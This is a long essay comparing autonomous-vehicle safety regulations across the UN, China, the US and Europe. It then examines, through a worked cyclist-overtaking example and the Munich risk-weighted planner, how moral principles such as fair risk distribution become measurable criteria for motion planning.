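In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree common vehicle rules, approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries with type approval. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

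Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States among the regulation's supporters. It forecast that the regulation would enter into force within about a month, whereas the British government expected early 2027. The rules become binding on manufacturers only in countries that apply them, so endorsement alone is not enough.

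A driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" and must not create unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. Manufacturers show this with a *safety case* (a structured argument backed by evidence) rather than a fixed set of tests, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They must also have a safety management system and monitor their vehicles on the road.

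Manufacturers have considerable freedom to decide what a competent and careful driver is. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance would have them explain how they determine and apply this standard, with allowance for national differences. They could compare the car with a reference driver, check it against a list of good driving behaviours, or do both, and no approach counts as better. One manufacturer's car could therefore overtake cyclists whenever there is physically room while another's waits for more space, and both could satisfy the same rule.

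Regulators can set the numbers themselves. An earlier rule, UN Regulation No. 157, covers systems that keep a car in its lane. The text on Lexploria requires a gap of at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front at 60 km/h, so the regulator has made part of an everyday choice about risk. For some conditions without a specific requirement, the regulation uses a competent and careful driver as the standard.

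Governments may still add more detail. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, China, Britain, the United States and others proposed a second phase of work in November 2026. It would include at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts by January 2029.

### China

China has separated its ethical guidance from its binding safety standard. The science ministry issued the guidance in July 2025 for developers, manufacturers and users. *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang, 2025) reports that the guidance calls for minimising harm to people in unavoidable accidents and also addresses algorithmic discrimination. It assigns responsibility by level of automation: a human driver is responsible when using an assistance system, while at full automation the driving system generally bears primary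 responsibility. Since software can't pay compensation or go to prison, the rule for full automation still leaves open which company or person is responsible for a crash.

The guidelines put the protection of human life first, inside or outside the vehicle. *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* (Li, 2025) adds that they call for documentation of the algorithms and public access to it, on the grounds that the public has a right to know. This goes further than the British draft, whose principles omit explainability. But these are guidelines, and Wang and Li describe no formula for weighing a passenger's risk against a cyclist's.

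China released its final, binding standard in the summer of 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). It covers Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need a person to take over within their operating limits. Manufacturers must test the systems in simulation, on tracks and on roads.

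The benchmark in China's standard resembles the British and UN ones. According to The Standard's *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles* (2026), it is the safety of a "qualified and attentive human driver", with no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. "Attentive" is narrower than "careful", at least in English, because a driver can watch a cyclist attentively and still pass too close.

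The draft the Chinese government circulated in the spring would have required the car to minimise overall risk and to reduce the severity of any collision. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* points out that the draft was full of undefined words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient". Since an authority has to approve each model, these words leave officials considerable discretion. A manufacturer might learn what counts as sufficient room for a cyclist only when an official rejects its car.

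China is also revising its road traffic law. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that under the draft lawmakers first considered in August 2026, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic violations committed in self-driving mode unless it proved that the driving system had nothing to do with them. This would give companies a reason to obey traffic rules, but no added reason to avoid unfair manoeuvres that are legal.

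### The United States

American federal rules barely address ethics. In 2016, NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* included ethical considerations among 15 topics for manufacturers to address in a voluntary safety assessment. Its example, which was close to the wide pass, was a car whose lane is blocked and that can proceed only by crossing a double yellow line, so mobility conflicts with legality and the safety of oncoming traffic. The agency wanted companies to resolve such conflicts openly, with input from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users. The guidance that replaced this policy in 2017 listed 12 topics and omitted ethics.

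Discussing the Chinese proposal in the spring of 2026, Sidley noted that the United States still had no national substantive safety standards for self-driving vehicles. It also explained that the UN approach would be legally difficult to copy, because federal vehicle standards have to be objective and specific enough for manufacturers to certify their own vehicles against them. A minimum passing distance could meet that requirement, but a rule that a car must drive like a careful person probably would not. US regulators might therefore eventually have to publish numbers that other countries leave to the manufacturer.

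For now, states make most decisions about driving on the road. California's freeway ban and its new system of citations respond to hazards and traffic violations, and Texas requires a driverless car to be able to obey traffic law. These rules don't specify how a planner should divide risk between people when it has several legal options.

### The rules compared

The table sets out the position for each instrument. "General test" means that the matter falls under the instrument's overall safety standard.

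| Instrument | Unavoidable harm | Personal characteristics | Passengers against outsiders | Vulnerable road users | Who documents the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission, 2017 (advice) | People before animals and property | Must not count | Uninvolved people must not be sacrificed | No separate rule | Programming guidance should be public and independently reviewed |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e (binding) | Human life has priority | Must not count between lives | Not ranked | Covered by traffic law | Manufacturer declares compliance |
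| EU expert group, 2020 (advice) | Should follow from a fair everyday distribution of risk | No separate recommendation for crashes | No group worse off than with human drivers | Extra care, to equalise protection | Makers explain, others can audit |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (binding) | Avoid or reduce the collision | Must not count between lives | Outsiders' lives not below passengers' | Vulnerability taken into account | Manufacturer, for the approval authority |
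| British safety principles, 2026 (draft) | Minimise potential harm | No separate principle | No disproportionate increase for any group | Particular consideration | Left to other parts of the system |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (binding where applied) | General test | General test | General test | General test | Manufacturer, in the safety case |
| Chinese ethics guidelines, 2025 (advice) | Minimise harm to people | Concern about algorithmic discrimination | Protect people inside and outside | Covered by protection of life | Algorithms documented and accessible |
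| Chinese safety standard (binding from July 2027) | General test | General test | General test | General test | Manufacturer, in a safety file |
| US federal rules | No specific standard | No specific standard | No specific standard | No specific standard | No specific duty |

The explicit bans apply only when danger to life is unavoidable. When a car is behind a cyclist, an ordinary traffic rule often affects its behavior more than any ethics clause does.

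The local law in the invented example sets no minimum passing distance, but many real places do. German drivers must leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist in town and 2 metres outside it. The British Highway Code advises at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph, and more at higher speeds. The close pass leaves 0.8 metres, so it would break German law and fall short of the British advice.

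California requires drivers to leave at least three feet, or about 0.9 metres, when passing a cyclist, which also rules out the close pass unless traffic makes it impossible to leave that much room. In that case, the driver may slow down and pass if this doesn't endanger the cyclist. A planner therefore needs a threshold for how much risk counts as endangering someone, and the statute doesn't give one.

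Legislators have already put cyclists' safety ahead of drivers' time in passing rules of this kind. Such a rule is easy to build into a planner and easy to check, but it covers only the pass itself, so a car that keeps 1.6 metres away while passing may still have spent the previous minute three metres behind the cyclist.

### The ethical judgment in "careful and competent"

Where no specific rule applies, Britain and the UN rely on the standard of a careful and competent driver. Competence is mostly skill, such as spotting a cyclist early and holding a steady line. Care also involves regard for other people, so a highly skilled driver who squeezes past cyclists without ever hitting one might still not be careful.

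To answer the question for the close pass, an examiner has to decide whether saving a passenger one minute justifies the extra risk to the cyclist. The pass is within the example's safety limit, so measuring overall safety won't settle this. Two examiners could agree on every number and still disagree about the pass, because one thinks a careful driver would wait and the other doesn't. Their disagreement would be ethical, but they would report it as a finding about safety.

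British traffic law has long required both competence and consideration for others. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, it is an offence to drive below the standard of a competent and careful driver or without reasonable consideration for others. Asked in the government's call for evidence what careful and competent driving involves, people listed both driving skills, such as vehicle control and hazard perception, and particular care for vulnerable road users.

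The government tested the phrase on the public in six workshops at three locations. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes the method as deliberative, so participants had time to learn about the subject and discuss trade-offs before forming a view. Participants moderately supported the benchmark, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the standard of an average driver, but they often found it ambiguous. They described careful driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving exam as a benchmark.

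The standard's focus on behaviour is a good argument for it. In 2022 the Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, set out three possible benchmarks: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a car that is safer overall than the average driver. A fleet that made a million close passes could easily meet the third benchmark, and could meet the second as long as it hit nobody. Only the first lets a regulator object to a close pass before anyone is hurt.

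The standard also has practical advantages. It applies equally to an explicit planner and to a neural network whose weights nobody can interpret, and it covers situations that no legislator foresaw. A government can enforce it by refusing to authorise a car that falls short, whereas it can do little about a company that disregards an ethics guideline. The Department for Transport adds that a stricter standard could delay the deployment of cars that might save lives, and that industry knew of no measurable standard higher than "careful and competent".

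Some respondents thought the standard too low for machines that never get tired or distracted. A more basic problem is that asking what a careful human driver would do gives engineers little help in choosing a policy where humans and planners differ most. A careful driver can't tell a risk of 2 millionths from one of 8 millionths, and doesn't decide in advance for ten thousand other cars. People may forgive a driver who panics and swerves the wrong way at the last second, but a planner follows a policy that somebody had months to consider.

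Training data raises a similar difficulty. Under the tenth British principle, data from human drivers should represent people who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules. That standard doesn't clearly exclude a sober, attentive driver who passes cyclists with 0.8 metres to spare where that is legal.

Calling the decision a safety matter can also hide who made the ethical choice. If a manufacturer chooses its own model of a careful driver and an official accepts it as part of a technical file, they may have decided how much risk cyclists should bear without either regarding it as an ethical question. If the public never sees that choice, it can't object. Courts have applied the careful-driver standard to human drivers for decades without a theory of risk distribution, and defenders can cite this in reply. But courts give their reasons in public and decide one case at a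 time, while a single safety case may settle how cars carry out millions of overtakes.

On balance, the standard seems worth keeping because the alternatives would allow more bad driving. Its secrecy is easier to fix than its vagueness. Regulators could require each manufacturer to publish how its version of the careful driver behaves behind a cyclist, including the gap it keeps, its passing speed and how long it will wait.

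## Turning a moral principle into a measurable criterion

Before a manufacturer can publish how its cars behave behind a cyclist, someone has to turn a moral principle into numbers that a planner can calculate. Few people would object to the principle "do not endanger cyclists for the sake of your own time", but an engineer can't tell from it alone whether a particular close pass is acceptable.

Turning a moral principle into a measurable criterion first requires six decisions: whose interests count, what the planner measures, which inputs it may use, where the threshold lies, which exceptions apply, and what the car does if no option meets the criterion. For each decision, two reasonable choices lead to opposite verdicts on the close pass.

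### From principle to criterion

"Cyclists" could mean the individual cyclist in front of the car or cyclists as a group. If the criterion applies to the individual, the close pass fails, because it raises that person's risk from 1 in a million to 8 in a million to save the passenger a minute. If it applies to the group, a fleet that injures half as many cyclists as human drivers could make close passes and still comply. The group version is easier to check against crash records, but the individual version is closer to the principle, since each pass endangers a particular person.

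When a car passes a cyclist, its planner could measure the gap, the closing speed, the cyclist's risk or the fear the pass causes. A minimum gap of 1.5 metres rules out a close pass, while a limit of 10 in a million on the cyclist's risk can allow one. Anyone with a camera can check the gap, but a fixed minimum ignores speed, and 0.8 metres is much safer at walking pace than at 50 km/h. A risk figure takes speed into account but depends on the manufacturer's own predictions.

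Neither measure covers fear. Tolksdorf and colleagues describe a car that overtakes through another vehicle's blind spot and cuts in front of it. This may be objectively safe, but the people in the slower vehicle may feel in serious danger. To write a criterion for fear, someone would have to ask cyclists which gaps and speeds frighten them. The planner would then use those gaps and speeds as a proxy for fear.

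The choice of inputs can also change what the planner is allowed to do. Suppose the limit on the cyclist's risk is 6 millionths, and a helmet lowers the risk of the close pass from 8 millionths to 5.6. A planner that takes helmets into account may then pass closely if the cyclist wears one, while a planner that ignores helmets has to assume 8 and wait. Including the helmet makes the estimate more accurate, but the car then gives less room to a cyclist who took the precaution of wearing one.

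A threshold needs a unit, such as risk per pass or risk per year, as well as a number. The close pass adds 7 millionths to the cyclist's risk, which is within a limit of 10 per pass. But if cars pass a commuter this way five times a day, 220 days a year, they add 7,700 millionths to the commuter's annual risk, or about 1 in 130. Under an annual limit of 1 in 1,000, each of those passes could add only 0.9 millionths.

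Geisslinger and colleagues suggest using the current safety of human driving as a first indication of how much risk is acceptable, though they expect the public to demand that self-driving cars be much safer.

If a cyclist waves the car past, whether the car makes a close pass or waits depends on whether the criterion includes an exception for consent. Such an exception seems reasonable, since the principle is there to protect the cyclist. However, a wave can look like a hand signal for a turn, and a car that mistakes a turn signal for a wave will pull alongside just as the cyclist moves out. A medical emergency in the car is another plausible exception, but the passenger's word may be the only evidence of it.

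Finally, there may be no option that meets the criterion. Suppose the criterion allows no added risk to the cyclist, but a truck is coming up so fast from behind that the car can't wait. The car is no longer passing to save the passenger time, but the planner still has to choose between a close pass and a wide one, and both add risk to the cyclist. If it falls back on the lowest total risk, it chooses the close pass, which has a total risk of 9 millionths compared with 10 for the wide pass, but if it falls back on the lowest risk to the cyclist, it chooses the wide pass, which exposes the cyclist to a risk of 2 millionths instead of 8.

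A yes-or-no criterion is little use when a car has to break a rule. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a speed limit of 45 km/h. If the penalty is 1 for any speed above the limit, a car that has to exceed it receives the same penalty however long it does so. They prefer a penalty that grows with the time spent above the limit, or with that time multiplied by the excess speed.

Two choices at each of six points give 64 possible criteria, all of which an engineer could present as the same principle. One of them might read:

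> When the car passes a cyclist to save time, it must leave at least 1.5 metres and add no more than 2 millionths to that cyclist's risk, compared with staying behind. The planner must ignore helmets, age and sex. There are no exceptions. If no option complies, the planner chooses the one with the lowest risk to the cyclist.

WAIT and WIDE PASS meet this criterion, and CLOSE PASS fails it. WIDE PASS is still illegal. The criterion covers only cyclists, so the planner needs a separate one for the oncoming driver.

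### Proxies and the helmet problem

A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for what people care about. A planner can do well on the proxy and still treat people badly. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives the example of measuring damage in dollars. A car that minimised the cost of a crash would hit the cheaper of two vehicles. If it minimised injury, it would hit the vehicle with the better safety rating or, in the case of the two motorcyclists, the rider with the helmet.

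Proxies for danger can also mislead. Goodall describes an American study in which researchers fitted cars with sensors and used thresholds to detect near-crashes. The thresholds also picked up the "flying pass", in which a driver approaches a stopped queue at high speed and abruptly moves into a turning lane. The sensor data for the two often looked the same, so the researchers had to check video of the drivers' faces for signs of alarm. A regulator who counted sudden swerves would have the same problem.

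In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) compares software designed to hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without to a targeting algorithm. Lin warns that such software might lead some motorcyclists to stop wearing helmets and some buyers to avoid makes of car known for safety. Designers could instead choose to have the car hit the rider without a helmet, on the grounds that this rider was reckless. But Lin points out that this is a judgment about justice, so the decision no longer rests on harm alone.

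The incentive to leave a helmet at home is probably weak, because forced choices between two riders are so rare that a helmet would protect its wearer far more often than it made them a target. The unfairness is a stronger objection, and it also arises in ordinary driving. A planner that lets every cyclist's risk rise to the same limit can pass helmeted cyclists closely enough to put them in as much danger as cyclists without helmets. The car's passengers then get a faster trip because the cyclist bought a helmet.

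Engineers can prevent this by leaving helmets out of the inputs, at the price of a less accurate estimate of harm.

### Facts that sensors can't supply

Some principles depend on why people are in danger. Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that when a crash is unavoidable, the people responsible for the danger should bear more of the risk.

In one of Kauppinen's cases, three young men race each other home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can't stop, and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where another man is walking back to work. Steering towards him would put one life at risk instead of three, but Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong, because the man would be exposed to a danger that the other three created for fun.

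In a parallel case, the three are running a marathon, and misleading signs have sent them off the closed course and into traffic. They could not have known this, so they have as strong a claim to protection as the man on the footpath. Kauppinen therefore thinks the driver should steer towards the one man.

On Kauppinen's account, people are at least minimally responsible for a dangerous situation if they could have known that their action might create it, could have done something else without unreasonable sacrifice, and acted voluntarily. Someone who runs into the road to escape a terrorist attack has no reasonable alternative and so isn't responsible. Being responsible in this sense doesn't mean deserving to be hurt. The account builds on the philosopher Jeff McMahan's work on self-defence, in which people can lose a right not to be harmed without being to blame.

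A car's sensors may detect the same three people coming over a wall in all of these cases. Kauppinen thinks that telling the cases apart takes a kind of mind-reading that cars lack and people are fairly good at. This would be a reason to have humans drive in places where cars often meet pedestrians, even if that led to more accidents overall.

That conclusion is doubtful, because a human driver with a second to react is also unlikely to work out why somebody is running. The drivers in Kauppinen's cases know the reason only because it is given in the story. A modern car might recognise a race number, but neither it nor a human driver can see a wrong sign around the corner.

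Traffic law offers a measurable substitute for moral blame, and Geisslinger and colleagues' planner treats breaking a traffic rule as one sign of responsibility. But a pedestrian who runs out carelessly and one fleeing an attacker may break the same rule without being equally to blame.

Suppose a self-driving car goes out of control and can end up either in a ravine, with its passenger, or in a park, where it will hit a sunbather. Kauppinen also concludes that the car should by default put more of the risk on the passenger, who chose an activity that foreseeably endangers others. Applying this rule seems not to require knowing what anyone is thinking. Because a careful passenger's responsibility is small, Kauppinen suggests that the software might choose at random, with perhaps a 4 in 5 chance of endangering the passenger and a 1 in 5 chance of endangering the sunbather.

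The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin deny that the passenger is responsible, because the passenger did the same as every other user and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame, but that it would still be unfair for the sunbather to suffer for somebody else's choice. In Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*, Lin makes a similar case for putting a cyclist's safety above a driver's, since whoever introduces a new risk to society should perhaps bear most of it.

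However, the car may have no information about why its passenger is travelling. Kauppinen excuses a driver who is the only person able to get a heart attack victim to hospital in time, and the same reasoning might excuse a disabled passenger with no other way to travel. A default against passengers treats both of them the same as someone going out for lunch.

### Forbidden inputs that come back

Removing a forbidden input from the software doesn't always remove its influence. German and EU law forbid weighing lives by personal characteristics, but body size can stand in for age. Lin notes that if a car designed to protect its occupants had to hit something, it would hit the lightest object available. In the case of the girl and the grandmother, it would hit the girl without estimating anyone's age.

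A planner that minimises harm may favour children even if its harm model leaves out age. Geisslinger and colleagues' model leaves out age and gender but includes mass. If a planner estimated each pedestrian's mass from their size, it would calculate that a collision with a 1,500 kg car changes a 30 kg child's speed by 98 per cent of the relative speed between them, and an 80 kg adult's by 95 per cent. This small difference could decide a close choice in the child's favour.

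Age and sex also affect injury. Goodall cites an analysis of fatal American crashes in which a 70-year-old driver was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in the same collision, and a woman 28 per cent more likely than a man of similar age. A neural network trained to predict injuries from camera images may therefore learn to use height, gait or clothing as clues to age and sex. The more accurate its predictions, the more likely it is to have inferred the characteristics that the engineers left out.

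A car should slow down when it recognises a child by the road, so engineers shouldn't remove every clue to age. The planner needs body size to choose a safe speed past a school but shouldn't use it to choose whom to hit. Engineers can separate these uses in an explicit planner, but in a learned planner they have to test for the difference with pairs of cases that differ only in a pedestrian's size.

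### Thresholds, conflicts and exceptions

If the limit is 5 millionths of added risk, the car may pass a cyclist when the planner estimates 4.9 millionths but not when it estimates 5.1, though no planner can estimate risk that precisely. The planner also recalculates several times a second, so its estimate may cross the limit repeatedly, and the car could pull out, drop back and pull out again. Engineers can reduce this problem by letting the car start to pass only when the estimate is below the limit by a set margin.

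A company can also get round a threshold by dividing up the manoeuvre. If the software assesses the approach, the pass and the move back into position separately, and they add 2, 3 and 2 millionths to the risk, each stays within a limit of 5 although the whole manoeuvre adds 7. A penalty that rises smoothly with risk avoids both problems, but it lets enough saved time outweigh any risk, which the principle forbids.

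Better measurement won't settle a conflict between principles. When the car can't wait, people may agree on every figure for the two passes and still disagree about which to choose. Those who want the lowest total risk will prefer the close pass, while those who want to limit the highest risk to any one person will prefer the wide pass, where that risk is 4 millionths instead of 8.

Adding up small benefits raises a similar conflict. If the vehicle is a shuttle with 40 passengers, the close pass saves 40 minutes in total. Kauppinen thinks that weak claims don't count at all against much stronger ones. A driver who must choose between equal risks of permanently damaging a cyclist's arm and wrecking a thousand parked cars should risk the cars. By this reasoning, no number of saved minutes could justify a serious injury. It is less clear whether they could justify a 7-in-a-million risk of one.

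Software follows rules literally, so unstated exceptions cause trouble. Goodall adapts the first law of robotics from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov to say that a car may not injure anyone or allow anyone to come to harm. A car that followed this rule could not brake hard, because that can give passengers whiplash, and perhaps could not even leave the driveway.

Adding exceptions fixes such cases one at a time. A rule about passing cyclists soon needs exceptions for people pushing a bicycle, riding on a track behind a kerb, or riding two abreast, and then for electric scooters and horses. Goodall considers this somewhat futile, because new situations and road designs keep appearing and somebody needs the authority to decide each one.

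### Leaving some things open

Engineers need fewer exceptions if they don't try to rank every outcome. Censi and colleagues follow the maxim "good specifications specify little" by leaving some options unranked. Goodall proposes a few starting rules: property damage is preferable to injury, injury is preferable to death, and vulnerable road users come first. If the rules conflict or don't cover a situation, the car should brake and evade.

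A short list of criteria is easier to agree on, but those who write it give up control over whatever it leaves out, which may be the disputed part. For example, a criterion that covers only how a car passes a cyclist has the same gap as passing-distance laws, because each manufacturer can still decide how closely the car follows the cyclist beforehand.

### Weighing several moral theories

Another response is to accept that people will keep disagreeing about ethics and to treat the disagreement as a kind of uncertainty. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim applied the idea of moral uncertainty to self-driving cars in the opening chapter of *Robot Ethics 2.0* (Oxford University Press). In *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines*, Bogosian (2017) proposed designing machines to be fundamentally uncertain about morality.

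The best-known method comes from the philosopher William MacAskill. It gives each moral theory a *credence*, meaning a degree of confidence that the theory is correct, and gives each action a score under each theory. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, write the overall score of an action *a* as:

W(*a*) = sum over all theories *t* of C(*t*) × W*ₜ*(*a*)

Here C(*t*) is the credence in theory *t* and W*ₜ*(*a*) is the action's score under it.

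Suppose waiting behind the cyclist scores 0 under every theory. Under a theory that adds up everyone's benefits and places a high value on the saved minute, the close pass scores +1. Under a theory that forbids endangering others for convenience, it scores −10. With credences of 90 and 10 per cent in the two theories, the close pass scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, so the car waits. With credences of 95 and 5 per cent, it scores +0.45, so the car passes.

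If the strict theory's score were −1,000, the car would wait even if it had only 1 per cent credence in that theory. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) prove in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* that the weighted average is extremely vulnerable to this effect. In their example, a firefighting robot can help one collapsed person or try to reach four people who may have already left. It has 99 per cent credence in a theory that favours the four, but the theory with the remaining 1 per cent determines its choice because that theory's scores are thousands of times larger.

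Szabo and colleagues propose alternatives, including the weighted median, which they prove avoids the problem. In the cyclist example, with credences of 90 and 10 per cent, the median score of the close pass is +1, so the car passes. But the strict theory then has no influence until its credence reaches half, so a minority would always be overruled, however intensely it cared about cyclists' safety.

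All of these calculations require scores on a common scale, and no fact determines whether the strict theory's score should be −10 or −1,000. With the weighted average, whoever chooses that number may decide the result. The credences are also hard to justify. Martinho and colleagues replace them with the share of the population that holds each view, estimated from people's choices in an experiment. These shares are measurable, but a view's popularity isn't evidence that it is right.

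Weighing moral theories against each other also leaves the car's decisions without a simple justification. If a cyclist asked why the car passed so close, the answer would be a weighted score, and the cyclist might reject every theory that favoured the pass.

### Judging cases instead of writing rules

People can often recognise a bad overtake without being able to state the rule it breaks. Goodall compares ethics to translation, where programs that learned from examples did much better than those that followed experts' rules. Under Goodall's proposal, people would score possible actions in simulations and in recordings of crashes and near-crashes, taking as much time as they needed. A neural network would learn from the scores, within limits set by a few written rules.

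Learning from scored examples handles exceptions better than written rules do. With enough examples, a network might distinguish a cyclist riding steadily from one wobbling uphill, even though nobody had written a rule for either. It may also learn which passes look frightening.

With a neural network, engineers mainly lose the explanation. They can't easily correct the network when they don't know why it ranks one pass above another. If they train it on what people do rather than what people think is right, it may also copy selfish behaviour. Goodall gives the example of a driver who pushes a neighbouring vehicle into oncoming traffic to avoid a collision.

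A manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers in the network. Goodall thought that only long-term crash trends would reveal this, but running paired cases in simulation should reveal it sooner.

Whoever selects and prepares the recordings also influences whose interests count, because people who watch the close pass from the passenger's seat may well score it differently from people who watch it from the bicycle.

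## Weighing the risks to different people in one cost function

Engineers can turn several moral principles into numbers and add these up in a planner's cost function, so that each principle has some influence on every choice of path. The Munich planner that Geisslinger and colleagues described in a July 2022 preprint works this way. The version they published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023 has the same five principles and the same number of simulated scenarios. Geisslinger's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, corrects one of the preprint's formulas and gives fuller results.

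### A risk for each person on each path

The Munich planner generates trajectories for the next two seconds by combining different sideways positions with different target speeds. It then estimates the risk that each trajectory poses to every road user it has detected.

The planner calculates the probability of a collision from a neural network's predictions of other people's movements. For each moment, the network gives a most likely position and a bell curve around it, and the planner adds up the part of the curve that overlaps with the car's body. This calculation leaves out errors in detecting objects or in locating the car itself. Geisslinger also notes that the curves extend beyond the edge of the road, where a vehicle is very unlikely to be, so the planner underestimates the probability of a collision on the road.

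The harm estimate starts from the change in each party's speed. If A and B collide, the change for A is:

Δv = mB ÷ (mA + mB) × √(vA² + vB² − 2 × vA × vB × cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the relative speed. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle and is riding at 18 km/h in the same direction. The cyclist's speed changes by 30 km/h and the car's by 2 km/h. If two of these cars collide head-on at 50 km/h each, both change speed by 50 km/h.

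A second formula converts the change in speed into harm:

harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c₂))

The three constants come from the American crash records, and c₂ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The resulting chance of a serious injury follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. The drawback is that once a serious injury is almost certain, a crash that would probably kill someone scores barely higher than one they would probably survive.

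In the crash records, impacts on the driver's side also looked worse than impacts on the passenger's side, because the passenger seat is often empty. Geisslinger treated impacts on the two sides as equally severe to remove this bias against front-seat passengers.

A person's risk changes from moment to moment along a trajectory, and the planner keeps the highest value.

### The maximum acceptable risk

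A trajectory is valid only if it stays within the maximum acceptable risk. If any trajectories are valid, the planner adds up each one's costs for risk, discomfort and slow progress and chooses the one with the lowest total. Otherwise, it compares trajectories on risk alone.

Geisslinger demonstrated the limit on a simulated country road, where the car comes up behind a slow scooter while trucks approach in the opposite lane. Without a limit, the car overtakes, because the cost function penalizes driving far below the target speed more than the added risk. With a limit of 0.1 millionths, the car stays behind the scooter, although the software contains no rule about scooters or passing distances.

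In the cyclist example, suppose the risk limit applies to each person separately. A limit of 5 millionths excludes only the close pass, and the planner uses the cost function to choose between waiting and the wide pass. A limit of 0.1 millionths excludes every option, because even waiting exposes the cyclist to a risk of 1 millionth. The planner then waits without counting the delay, so the main effect of a very strict limit is to remove the passenger's time from the decision.

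A stricter limit isn't always safer. In Geisslinger's simulations, total harm across all collisions fell from 15.2 without a limit to 12.0 with a limit of 10 millionths, then rose to 12.7 with a limit of 1 millionth. Geisslinger attributes the rise to the simulated traffic, which didn't react to the car, so slowing down could cause a collision that a real driver would have prevented.

The limit also depends on how far ahead the planner calculates. Geisslinger found that with a horizon of one second, the planner could not properly assess the risk of overtaking the scooter, but two seconds was enough. In the cyclist example, the car spends four seconds over the line during the wide pass, so a planner with a two-second horizon would start the pass without having calculated how it ends.

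The preprint and the dissertation leave open what the limit should be. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning*, a companion paper, proposes approaching this question through risk-benefit analysis, as regulators do when approving medicines.

### Four moral terms

The risk part of the cost function combines four terms, partly because the European expert group had advised against relying on a single principle:

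risk cost = wₜ × T + wₑ × E + wₘ × M − wₜ × P

The weights wₜ, wₑ and wₘ set the influence of each principle. In the table, R is one person's risk and n is the number of road users.

| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| T, total risk | (R₁ + … + Rₙ) ÷ n | Keep the average risk low |
| E, inequality | Sum of the differences between all pairs of risks ÷ number of pairs | Avoid large gaps between people |
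| M, worst harm | (Largest harm to anyone)^γ | Protect whoever could suffer the worst injury |
| P, responsibility | (r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ) ÷ n | Give less weight to risks that people create themselves |

The term for the worst harm ignores probability, so it would otherwise be far larger than the other terms. The exponent γ shrinks it, since a number below 1 gets smaller when raised to a power above 1.

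In the responsibility term, r runs from 0 for someone with no responsibility to just under 1. The planner calculates the area that each road user can reach without breaking traffic law. If a possible collision lies outside the area a cyclist can legally reach, the cyclist is responsible for avoiding it. Drivers of motor vehicles also get a small r however well they drive, because their vehicles' mass endangers others. A driver who could run into the vehicle in front is responsible for keeping clear of it. The researchers left the exact values open.

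The preprint's formula for responsibility doesn't divide by n, the number of road users, which is a serious mistake. With three road users, the total-risk term counts a third of a cyclist's risk. If the cyclist's r is 0.5, the responsibility term subtracts half of the cyclist's risk, so together the two terms reward the planner for endangering the cyclist. Geisslinger recognises this danger in the dissertation and adds the division. The planner then gives less weight to a responsible person's risk, but never gains by raising it.

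Even in the corrected version, responsibility can affect ordinary driving. If the cyclist were riding illegally without lights and had an r of 0.5, the total-risk term would count their risk from the close pass as 4 millionths instead of 8. The planner would then pass closely for a smaller time saving than it would require with a law-abiding cyclist. Most people wouldn't consider that a fair consequence of riding without lights.

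### The cyclist example and the price of time

The total-risk and inequality terms are enough to show how the weights determine the choice. For the close pass, the risks are 1, 8 and 0 millionths, so the mean is 3. The differences between pairs are 7, 1 and 8, which average 5.33. The same calculation gives these figures for all three options:

| Option | Mean risk | Inequality | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
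| WAIT | 0.5 | 0.67 | 60 s |
| CLOSE PASS | 3.0 | 5.33 | none |
| WIDE PASS | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2 s |

The actual planner is slightly more complicated than this description. The car can calculate its own risk of colliding with everyone around it, but it calculates other people's risk of colliding only with the car. Comparing totals would therefore overstate the car's risk relative to theirs, so Geisslinger compares the risks from individual collisions instead.

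On risk alone, waiting is best under both terms. If the car can't wait, the close pass has a mean risk 0.33 lower than the wide pass, but its inequality is 4 higher. The wide pass therefore has the lower combined cost when the inequality weight is more than one twelfth of the total-risk weight.

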